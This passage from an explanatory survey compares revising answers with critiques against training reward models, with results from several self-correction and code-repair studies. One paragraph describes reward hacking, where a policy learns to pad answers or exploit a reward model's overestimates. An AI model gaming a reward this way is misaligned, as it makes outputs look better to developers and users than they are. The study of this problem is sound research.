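The policy improved on all three tests, which is better evidence that the reward model is useful than its accuracy on pairs. However, the result comes from a short training run on a small model.

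### One critique, two uses

CriticGPT's critique of the `/safedir` function identifies risks from both similarly named directories and symbolic links (files that point to another location). It recommends using Python's `commonpath` function or a more robust method.

In revision, the model receives this text in its prompt along with the function and replaces the faulty line. The user gets a safer program after one more model call, but the result depends on how well the model uses the advice. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, which defeats the similar-name trick, but it doesn't follow symbolic links. A model that follows the suggestion literally fixes only the first problem, while a more capable model would also resolve the links. In either case, the next person who asks for such a function may get the original mistake.

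In reward modelling, a contractor reads the critique and marks the function down. That label alone barely changes the reward model, but with thousands of others it may help the model give lower scores to insecure path checks in programs that nobody has reviewed. A score of 0.2 still doesn't identify the faulty line. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a low mark for factual correctness doesn't show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words.

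| | Revising the answer | Training a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A critique of this answer | Thousands of comparisons, some or all with critiques |
| Training cost | None with a capable model | Training the reward model, and often a policy too |
| Cost per answer | A critique and a revision | N answers and N scores, or nothing extra with a trained policy |
| Reuse | None, unless developers train on the result | New answers, and new tasks similar to the training data |
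| What a person can inspect | The critique and the change | A number, sometimes with a critique |
| Typical failure | A wrong critique, or a revision that ignores or misapplies it | A high score for a bad answer |

The gap in data requirements is smaller if developers train special models for revision. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained one model to give feedback and another to edit, using about 82,000 examples of human feedback and 14,000 of human edits from more than 7,000 annotators. Different people wrote the feedback and the edits, and the researchers left out answers that were already perfect or so bad that an editor would have to start again.

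A readable critique is also less of an advantage in a reward model than it seems. In CLoud, the scoring layer receives the answer as well as the critique, so the score may depend on something the critique doesn't mention. A generative reward model can make the right choice but give a wrong argument for it, as the figures for EnGRICH show. Someone who uses a critique to revise an answer can at least compare the advice with the change.

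A reward model's errors matter more as people rely on it more. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0.8, 0.7 and 1.1. Best-of-3 selection returns the worst answer, because choosing the highest score favours overestimates as well as good answers. A larger N makes a large overestimate more likely. Training a policy can make this worse, since the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This problem is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. For example, Ye and colleagues note that reward models can come to favour longer answers, and a policy can then raise its score by padding.

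### When each use is stronger

The best argument for revision is that it can produce an answer the model would almost never write unaided. If 5% of a model's first attempts at the file function are secure, 16 attempts will include a secure one 56% of the time, and a good reward model can pick it out. The chance falls to 1.6% if only one attempt in a thousand is secure, so even a perfect reward model will usually have no secure attempt to choose. With a critique that identifies the flaw, the model can fix its first draft instead. Revision also suits one-off work, such as a legal letter or an unusual program, where a person has specific objections and no reason to collect thousands of comparisons.

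Reward models work better when the same kind of task recurs often and the policy already writes good answers fairly often. The human judgements used for training can then be applied to many later answers. Wu notes that a trained reward model can also be used across tasks, whereas a reward built from fixed rules usually fits only one. The policy also doesn't have to understand criticism, which helps with small models that revise badly. Saunders and colleagues' experiments with summaries suggest that a score can also reflect flaws that a model fails to put into words.

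### Scoring the revisions

The two uses can also be combined. A system can score the draft and every revision with a reward model and return the best, much as Self-Refine does on some tasks with the model's own scores. Because the draft is one of the candidates, a revision that makes it worse does no harm if the reward model scores it lower than the draft. Imitation learning from Language Feedback used a similar step to choose its training examples. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024) describes a system that returns the highest-scoring answer after up to K rounds and also uses that score as the training reward for the whole session, so an early failure doesn't lower the reward if a later attempt succeeds.

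Scores can also improve the editing model. Wang and colleagues found that theirs often copied the original answer unchanged. They suspect that copying was an easy way to do well in fine-tuning, because human edits keep most of the opening text. They therefore collected 3,274 examples in which a good edit could be compared with a bad one or with no edit, and used them to train a model to tell the difference. With multiple drafts, critiques and edits per question, their system of 70-billion-parameter models scored 92.7 on Arena Hard in March 2025, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek-R1. The lead is small given that their system wrote many more answers, and both models are now old.

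A critic can also learn from the revisions it leads to. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept a code-writing model fixed and rewarded a critic when its feedback led to successful corrections. Using the trained critic to guide repeated revisions produced relative improvements of up to 106.1% on difficult programming tests, and the critic also worked as an accurate generative reward model. A critic must also recognise which answers need correcting, so *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a two-stage method that trains it both to judge whether an answer is right and to give useful feedback. The method doesn't assume that an answer key or outside tool will judge the answers when the critic is in use.

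EnGRICH provides evidence that training a reward model to score answers can also make its critiques useful for revision. Li and colleagues gave its critiques to two other models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 14B, and asked them to revise answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and open-ended requests. The answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those from the competing reward models, although EnGRICH was trained with rewards only for judging answers and explaining its judgements.

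## Whether the gain comes from the critique, the answer key or extra attempts

An answer can improve after a critique for reasons other than the critique. The loop may have used the correct answer to choose which drafts to revise, the model may have succeeded because it had more attempts, or the second prompt may have supplied something the first left out. Huang and colleagues tested each of these explanations in 2023, and most of the gains they examined disappeared.

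### The same loop with and without labels

Huang and colleagues chose three question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction: GSM8K (mathematics), CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each) and HotpotQA. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 on 200 questions from each. They tested both models on the same 100 HotpotQA questions.

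Oracle stopping used the labels to end the loop at the first correct answer. Without labels, the model's own output determined whether it kept its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Oracle stopping | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
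| | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Oracle stopping raised every score, but after two rounds without labels, every score was below its starting point. The wording of the review prompt affected the size of the drop, but scores fell with all three versions that Huang and colleagues tried on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points. Llama 2 70B lost at least 4 points with each version, and with one it fell from 62.0% to 30.5%.

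On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often sound relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards a wrong option.

In one successful case, a party host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The model subtracted the four absent friends and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. On review, it corrected the answer to $24. In a failed case, someone eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5. The model correctly calculated that a 30-day supply would cost $75, but when prompted to find problems with this answer, it reported a calculation mistake that wasn't there.

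Totals like those in the table don't show how many answers the model corrected and how many it spoiled. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out the possible counts for GPT-4 on GSM8K. Without labels, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 in one round. Nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the model corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. With oracle stopping, the loop never revised a right answer, and the number of right answers rose to 195, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four.

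### What guessing would achieve

An answer key is especially helpful on multiple-choice questions. Suppose GPT-3.5 answers a CommonSenseQA question and a guesser then takes over. The guesser hears only "wrong" and picks at random from the options that nobody has tried. GPT-3.5 gets 24.2% of the questions wrong. The first guess is right for a quarter of those, because four options remain, and the second guess is right for a third of what is left:

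75.8 + 24.2 × 1/4 + 18.15 × 1/3 = 87.9

This is arithmetic, not an experimental result from Huang and colleagues. With oracle stopping, GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points to reach 89.7%, and the guesser would have gained 12.1. That doesn't prove GPT-3.5 was guessing, but a gain of this size is very weak evidence that it understood its mistakes.

The comparison with guessing looks worse for GPT-4. Guessing on the questions it first got wrong would raise accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, but GPT-4 reached only 85.5%. It probably kept repeating answers the loop had already rejected, since Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to stick to its first answer.

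Stechly and colleagues observe that anyone can solve an n-option question with at most n − 1 rejections by not repeating an answer. They therefore tested on puzzles with so many possible answers that ruling out a handful makes little difference. This method also doesn't work on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number.

### When a round of revision helps

Without an answer key, a round of revision has to repair more answers than it spoils, as in Dastidar's formula. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, call the share of wrong answers that become right the Error Correction Rate (ECR), and the share of right answers that become wrong the Error Introduction Rate (EIR). If a is the accuracy before the round, revision helps when (1 − a) × ECR is greater than a × EIR. Dividing both sides by (1 − a) × EIR gives

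ECR / EIR > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side grows quickly as the model gets better. The table shows the effect on 1,000 questions if each round changes 4% of the right answers to wrong ones.

| Accuracy before | a / (1 − a) | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers available | ECR needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| 75% | 3 | 30 | 250 | 12% |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
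| 95% | 19 | 38 | 50 | 76% |
| 97% | 32 | 39 | 30 | Impossible |

Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for an EIR above 1/19, or about 5.3%. Better models' remaining errors may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. With an ECR of 16.7%, the DeepSeek model would become less accurate overall if it changed more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

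The rates also show where repeated rounds will end up. If they stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches a ceiling, according to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). In Liu and Meng's terms, the ceiling is

ECR / (ECR + EIR)

If each round of revision corrects 12% of the wrong answers (the ECR) and makes 4% of the right answers wrong (the EIR), accuracy gradually approaches 75%, whatever its starting point. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 62.4% after one round, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.6%.

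Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA. Accuracy stayed level or improved only for models with an EIR below about 0.5%. The loop raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change it for o4-mini. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

Liu and Meng then tested the effect of lowering one model's EIR. With an EIR of 2%, GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points. It could lose at most two points in one round at that rate, so the damage must have built up over several rounds. When they prompted the model to verify its answer before changing anything, its EIR fell to zero and it gained 0.2 points instead. They conclude that a better prompt can stop the harm, but that real gains require a higher ECR, which probably takes training.

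For a single round, the break-even condition is true by arithmetic. Liu and Meng's prompt experiment is a more useful test because it checks whether lowering the EIR is enough to stop a loop from making answers worse. The 0.5% boundary is less general because it depends on how accurate the models were and how often they fixed their errors. It could be quite different on harder questions.

The two rates also depend on the task and prompt, so they aren't fixed properties of a model. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems after being shown another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% alone and 67.4% with Mistral's solutions, because it repaired 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones. Mistral scored 34.6% alone and 85.2% with Llama's solutions, with 263 repairs and 10 new errors. Mistral easily passed the break-even test, but the extra step was barely worth running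 because the result was only 1.4 points above Llama's score alone.

### A better first prompt

Self-Refine improved results on CommonGen-Hard, which requires writing with 20 to 30 given concepts, largely because its first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use every concept. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to that prompt, asking for a paragraph that "includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts", and reran the experiment with GPT-3.5.

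| First prompt | First answer, concepts covered (%) | After self-correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first published | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One call with the better prompt beat seven calls with the original prompt. Adding self-correction to the better prompt made the result worse, as it had on the reasoning questions.

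Kamoi and colleagues made this a general requirement. A study that claims a model can correct its answers should start from the best answers the model can give with the same resources. By this standard, comparing RARR's edited passages with the drafts is unfair, because RARR searches the web only after the draft exists, and the model could have searched before writing. Self-Debugging and CRITIC's arithmetic programs meet this standard, because a program can't be run until the model has written it.

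Constitutional AI doesn't provide a fair comparison between first and revised replies, because the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless reply. Its rewrites therefore can't show that the model improved on its best effort, though this matters little because the purpose was to produce training data. Kamoi and colleagues accept that an unfair comparison can still be used to test whether the final answers are better than those from another method.

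The survey "When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" argues that the bottleneck is writing reliable feedback, not using it. It makes an exception for tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as the lists of names in Chain-of-Verification. It also found that fine-tuning can make self-correction work, although many of the training sets had more than 100,000 examples. Few of the papers it covered compared revision with a strong alternative that used a similar amount of computation, so in 2024 it was still unclear whether revision was the better use of it.

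### Voting with the same number of answers

For questions with a short answer, the simplest alternative is self-consistency. The model answers the question several times and the system returns the most common answer. This needs no critique or checker.

Huang and colleagues compared majority voting over separate answers with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. The study that introduced debate had tested it on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts on all 1,319 problems in the test set, with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. A single GPT-3.5 answer, without debate or voting, was right 76.7% of the time.

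| Answers generated | Debate (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a majority vote among the same number of answers. A second round of debate didn't improve accuracy, while adding three more answers to the vote raised it by almost three points. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is another way of finding the answer on which most copies of the model agree.

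Later work has found the same for self-critique in small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is a vote among seven fresh answers. In its tests on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and Reflexion both did worse than voting when the methods used the same number of tokens.

Reasoning models haven't reversed this result on competition mathematics. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared voting among separate answers with answering repeatedly in sequence on AIME 2025. Voting did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whether the follow-up prompt was "Please re-answer" or asked the model to find problems with its last answer. Neither prompt gave the model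 any outside information, so the result doesn't apply to loops with a search engine or a test suite. Voting is also hard to use on essays and programs, where two good answers rarely match word for word.

### Repair trees and equal budgets

If a checker recognises correct answers, the model can leave them alone and revise only failed drafts. Revision is then better than starting again if it succeeds more often than fresh attempts using the same compute. Let r be the chance that a revision succeeds and p the chance that a fresh attempt does. If the critique takes no extra compute, r must be greater than p. If the model needs a separate call to write the critique, the same compute allows two fresh attempts, so r must be greater than 1 − (1 − p)², the chance that at least one of them succeeds. When p is 0.4, r must be greater than 0.64.

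The relevant p is the success rate on problems the model has already failed, which are harder than average. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 40%, but after a failed draft, a fresh attempt succeeds only about 13% of the time, because most failures come from problems it can't solve. This leaves a lot of room for a good critique to do better than a fresh attempt.

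Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, measured this trade-off for programs. They arranged the attempts in a "repair tree". The task is the root, and n first programs branch from it. Each failed program gets m repairs, and the model writes a short explanation of the error before each one. A full tree therefore contains

n + n × m

programs, and Olausson and colleagues compared its success rate with pass@k for the same number of fresh programs. Both methods used the full set of tests, so neither had a better answer key.

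Generating thousands of separate trees would have been too expensive, so the researchers built one very large tree for each problem, with 50 initial programs, and randomly drew 1,000 smaller trees from it for each combination of n and m. The main problems were 300 tasks from APPS, a set that ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems.

The split between first programs and repairs mattered more than the total number of programs. With ten first programs and one repair of each, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many APPS problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh ones. Repeated repairs of a program that is far from right mostly fail, and Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, which a repair can then fix.

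Repair improved GPT-4's results on APPS by at most 8% over writing fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on APPS overall, and only when it started with many programs, but it gained up to 34% on the competition-level problems. On HumanEval, Code Llama 13B gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly all the problems, gained up to 3%. With small budgets, repair often gave no benefit.

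Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate also favors repair, because it leaves out the tokens used for explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison by counting tokens and found the same overall trends.

### Better critiques, same model

Olausson and colleagues then changed only the source of the explanation. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained Code Llama's errors, or GPT-4 explained those of GPT-3.5, the weaker model did better than with its own self-repair or fresh attempts at every budget. This has limited practical use, because anyone who can call GPT-4 for an explanation could also ask it for the program. But it does show that the weaker models could have repaired more programs with better explanations of the errors.

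The experiment with human critics is the study's best evidence that the content of a critique matters. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers and selected 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. Two of the programmers wrote feedback on each program, and GPT-4 wrote two explanations of its own. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each piece of feedback. Both conditions used the same starting programs, tests and number of attempts.

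| Difficulty | Repairs passing, GPT-4's feedback (%) | Repairs passing, human feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64 | 62.21 |
| Interview | 19.33 | 45.67 |
| Competition | 3.67 | 14.67 |
| All | 33.30 | 52.60 |

Only two of the 80 human comments contained a block of code or pseudocode, so the people weren't simply handing over the solution. Their comments were more accurate than GPT-4's, with 7 obviously wrong compared with 32. People also suggested a different overall approach somewhat more often, and in seven cases they expressed uncertainty, which GPT-4 never did.

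Forty programs is a small sample, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Olausson and colleagues also didn't record how long people spent on each program, so the experiment can't show that human feedback is worth its cost, or that it works better than spending the same money on fresh attempts.

### Sound verifiers and repeated sampling

Stechly and colleagues' graph-colouring and block-stacking tests were part of a larger experiment on exact checkers, which used 100 problems from each of four tasks. The other two were Game of 24, in which GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, and Mystery Blocksworld. The latter is the block-stacking task with object and action names disguised, so that a legal move might be "succumb object a". Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

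| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, verdict only | Exact checker, first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The fresh attempts also used the exact checker, but only to stop once an answer was correct. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, fresh attempts did about as well as any loop with feedback. On Game of 24, the loops did better than 15 fresh attempts but not better than 25.

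The comparison with 25 attempts is reasonable because a loop's prompt grows with every round. If each failed answer and its feedback together add as much text as the original task, the model reads 120 times the task's length over 15 rounds, compared with 25 times over 25 fresh attempts.

GPT-4 failed as its own checker on graph colouring because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The loop therefore usually discarded a correct answer and continued until it timed out with a worse one. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-critique helped.

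Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. That fits three of the four tasks, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would produce across 100 problems. Perhaps a faulty step in a plan is easier to repair than a clash of colours, where changing one point can cause a new clash elsewhere. But the disguised version of Blocksworld has the same structure, and the same kind of message didn't help there, so the model also has to understand the terms the checker uses to report an error.

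### Tools as a replacement for the answer key

Defenders of revision can reply that a test suite or search engine is not an answer key. Huang and colleagues agree and recommend using valid outside feedback whenever it exists. They describe a code executor as a perfect verifier if the task comes with tests that define the intended behaviour. When a task has such tests, as with TransCoder, the revision loop can run in practice as it did in the experiment.

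This answers the objection to oracle stopping, but it doesn't show that the critique helped, because fresh attempts can use the same tests, as they did in Olausson and colleagues' experiments. Tests available in practice may also be worse than a benchmark's. Olausson and colleagues note that real specifications are often incomplete and that individual pieces of code rarely have their own tests. In *ExecCritic*, model-written tests were much less useful than privileged ones on the harder problems.

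The case for feedback is stronger when it comes from search, because extra attempts from memory can't supply a fact the model lacks. The fair comparison is with a model that searches before answering, which did worse than CRITIC in Gou and colleagues' tests.

A direct way to test the critique is to replace it with useless text of the same length. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) recommends such controls for every capability developers add to an agent's prompt. Gehring and colleagues had already used one when they gave RLEF's models the test results of an unrelated program. The real feedback helped, but extra attempts could provide much of the same benefit.

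### Equal-cost comparisons on newer models

Small models still seem to do better with fresh attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that small code models solved more problems by starting again without seeing the failed program than by trying to repair it. Starting again also used the least compute of the strategies tested.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, is more positive about repair. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote Python programs. After each failure they received the error message, and they had up to four attempts at repair. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong result. This suggests that they used the messages,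 since a message about an undefined name practically contains the fix.

These gains are measured against the first program, so they include the benefit of extra attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracts the code, which lowered its first score to 73.2%. Some of its later "repairs" may have been programs that the software could finally read. Arimbur also compared repair with fresh attempts by tokens used, and found that repair becomes more advantageous as models become more capable. The two 2026 studies are therefore compatible, even though one recommends starting again and the other recommends repair.

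Strong models mostly repair programs for problems they could also have solved with a fresh attempt. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined repairs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming problems. A failed program was 36 times as likely to be repaired if another first attempt at the same problem had passed. In 38% to 49% of the cases where repair never succeeded, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts. On the hardest problems, keeping the full history in the prompt lowered the repair rate by 7.5 percentage points.

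A verdict of right or wrong, without a critique, can make later attempts more efficient if training has prepared the model to use it. *ReAPO* (2026) trains a model to retry after a checker rejects its answer. On AIME 2025, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made either separate attempts or pairs of attempts, in which the second followed a rejection of the first. The pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 separate attempts with about 1.7 times fewer answers. With only a few attempts, separate ones did slightly better.

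The strongest recent evidence for feedback comes from Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*. They define Seq@K as the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure, whereas pass@K uses independent attempts. They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks and compared retrying with feedback to independent sampling by cost in dollars, including the cost of the growing prompts. Both methods stopped at the first success.

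On 28 tasks from DKR, a test of reasoning in specialised fields, fresh attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 with feedback solved 50% within five attempts. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, feedback also tended to raise the success rate for the same cost. These differences are much larger than those Olausson and colleagues found with GPT-4, and extra attempts alone can't explain them.

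The answer key may account for part of the gains. Benchmarks of this kind grade answers against a list of requirements, and some critics in the study could see that list. On AdvancedIF, the model received the grader's diagnostics. Yen and colleagues found that critiques written with access to the grading list helped models fix far more of their failures. A model that learns which requirement it missed has received part of the answer key, even if it never sees a correct answer.

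Yen and colleagues defend this design as realistic because people who use an agent often know what they want and can tell it what is missing. The argument is good when a client asks for changes to a report, but weaker when someone asks a medical or legal question, since that person doesn't know what a good answer should contain.

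## Whether models use correct feedback

A correct critique improves an answer only if the model acts on it, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. Kamoi and colleagues think the difficulty is getting good feedback, and expect models to use it when they have it. Olausson and colleagues' code experiments support this view, since the same model made more repairs when it had better critics. But other researchers gave models correct, detailed feedback and found that many errors remained.

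*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has evidence that models use correct feedback, but also that they sometimes fail to. A large and a small model revised flawed responses, with and without feedback describing the flaw. On 2,000 responses with planted flaws, the large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without. On 1,000 more natural examples, it fixed 89% with feedback and 70% without. Feedback helped the small model more, raising its rate on the natural examples from 26% to 53%, but the model still failed to fix almost half of the flaws described to it.

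### Near-perfect critiques in *Feedback Friction*

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested near-ideal feedback on five solver models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16.

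After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full solution. It was instructed to explain which steps were wrong, or how to reach the answer, without revealing the answer. A filter replaced any exact match for the final answer with "[masked]". The solver then tried again for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt. The loop used oracle stopping, so accuracy could not fall between rounds.

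Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below the researchers' target, a gap of roughly five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA the shortfall was 3–8%. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication. No model got above 20% in base 16, even though the filter for those problems hid only the final sum and left the intermediate products visible.

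The content of the critiques mattered. The researchers also ran the three Llama models with feedback that said only that the answer was wrong. Final accuracy was higher with detailed critiques than with this minimal feedback, by 26.7 to 33.3 percentage points on AIME and 6.6 to 13.1 on GPQA. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because both versions allowed the same number and used the same stopping rule. Hints might explain some of it, since the filter caught only exact matches and a critique could still reveal most of a solution.

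On MMLU's four-option questions, the models could have found the answer by elimination, but they often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had rejected them.

### Target accuracy and persistent errors

The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that follows all the feedback it receives. It can be lower than 100%, because some of GPT-4.1 mini's critiques were bad. For the details, the paper refers to its sorting of persistent errors, which implies this calculation:

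target = final accuracy + (share of problems unsolved × share of those where the model resisted good feedback)

If a model ends at 80% accuracy and 70% of its remaining errors are cases of resistance, the target is 80 + 20 × 0.7 = 94%.

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, classified the cause of each failed run as resistance, poor feedback or something else, such as an ambiguous question. In a sample, its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

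| Task | Resistance (%) | Poor feedback (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |

The AIME figure covers only a handful of problems. "Resistance" is also a loaded word for these failures, because the label applies whenever a model fails to carry out good advice, even though the model may simply lack the skill. O4-mini could attribute a failure to the difficulty of the problem instead, but it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a model ignored the advice or couldn't follow it.

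Llama 4 Scout failed to follow correct advice on one geometry problem, which asked for the probability that a random point inside a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The model assumed that the points closer to the centre form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, which gives 1/4. According to the critique, the boundaries are oblique lines, each the perpendicular bisector of the segment from the centre to a corner. This is enough to solve the problem, because each line passes through the middle of one quarter of the rectangle and cuts it in half, so the answer is 1/2. When the researchers asked the model whether it had updated its understanding, it answered yes and correctly described the oblique boundaries. It then drew a square with sides parallel to the rectangle's and answered 1/4 again.

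More than 95% of the time, models answered that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time they answered that they would update their beliefs. These statements are not evidence that a model's next answer will be better.

Another of the paper's examples of resistance is much less convincing. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. This was wrong according to the answer key, and the critique included a hint to look for the cereal that breeders had targeted first, without naming it. The model answered wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat breeding in Mexico in the 1940s, so the model had good reason not to change its answer. Faulty answer keys would make models appear more resistant to feedback than they are.

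### Attempted remedies and possible causes

Dongwei Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of getting the Llama 4 models to stop repeating wrong answers. They first raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, slightly in each round. The answers became more diverse but hardly more accurate. They then also drew 25 answers per round, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better, but performance stayed below the target for every task they tried.

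The researchers also looked for reasons why models fail to use correct feedback. Neither familiarity with a subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, nor the length of a calculation had a consistent effect. Llama 4 Scout, for example, improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. A fixed set of hard questions didn't explain the failures either, because the three Llama models mostly failed on different ones. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model left unsolved, only two were unsolved by all three.

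Confidence did make a difference. The researchers measured it by semantic entropy. They sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated

H = −sum over groups i of P(i) log P(i)

where P(i) is the estimated probability of group i. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. The share of errors that the models corrected rose from almost none at the lowest entropy to between 40% and 80% at higher levels. Dongwei Jiang and colleagues conclude that confident answers resist correction. However, they sampled the 50 answers after showing the model the feedback. A model that ignores the feedback and repeats itself will have low entropy for that very reason, so the measure partly describes the resistance it is supposed to predict.

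The researchers suggest training models to accept feedback, as RLEF and RLTF do, but didn't have the computing power to try it on models of this size.

### Exact checkers and 19 models

Even GPT-4.1 mini with the answer key wrote some bad critiques. Haitong Jiang and colleagues, a separate team, avoided this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using only requirements that a short program can check. The program reports every remaining violation, using the same rules that decide whether a text passes, so the feedback is always correct and complete.

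They wrote or selected 480 cases for each of three kinds of constraint:

- Exact length: the text must have a set number of words, from 10 to 500, and include three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical: given words must appear, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

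For exact length, the feedback contains the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. For each of eight of the 19 models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the model met every requirement.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after 8 revisions | Lexical, after 8 | Compositional, after 8 | Mean after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
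| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
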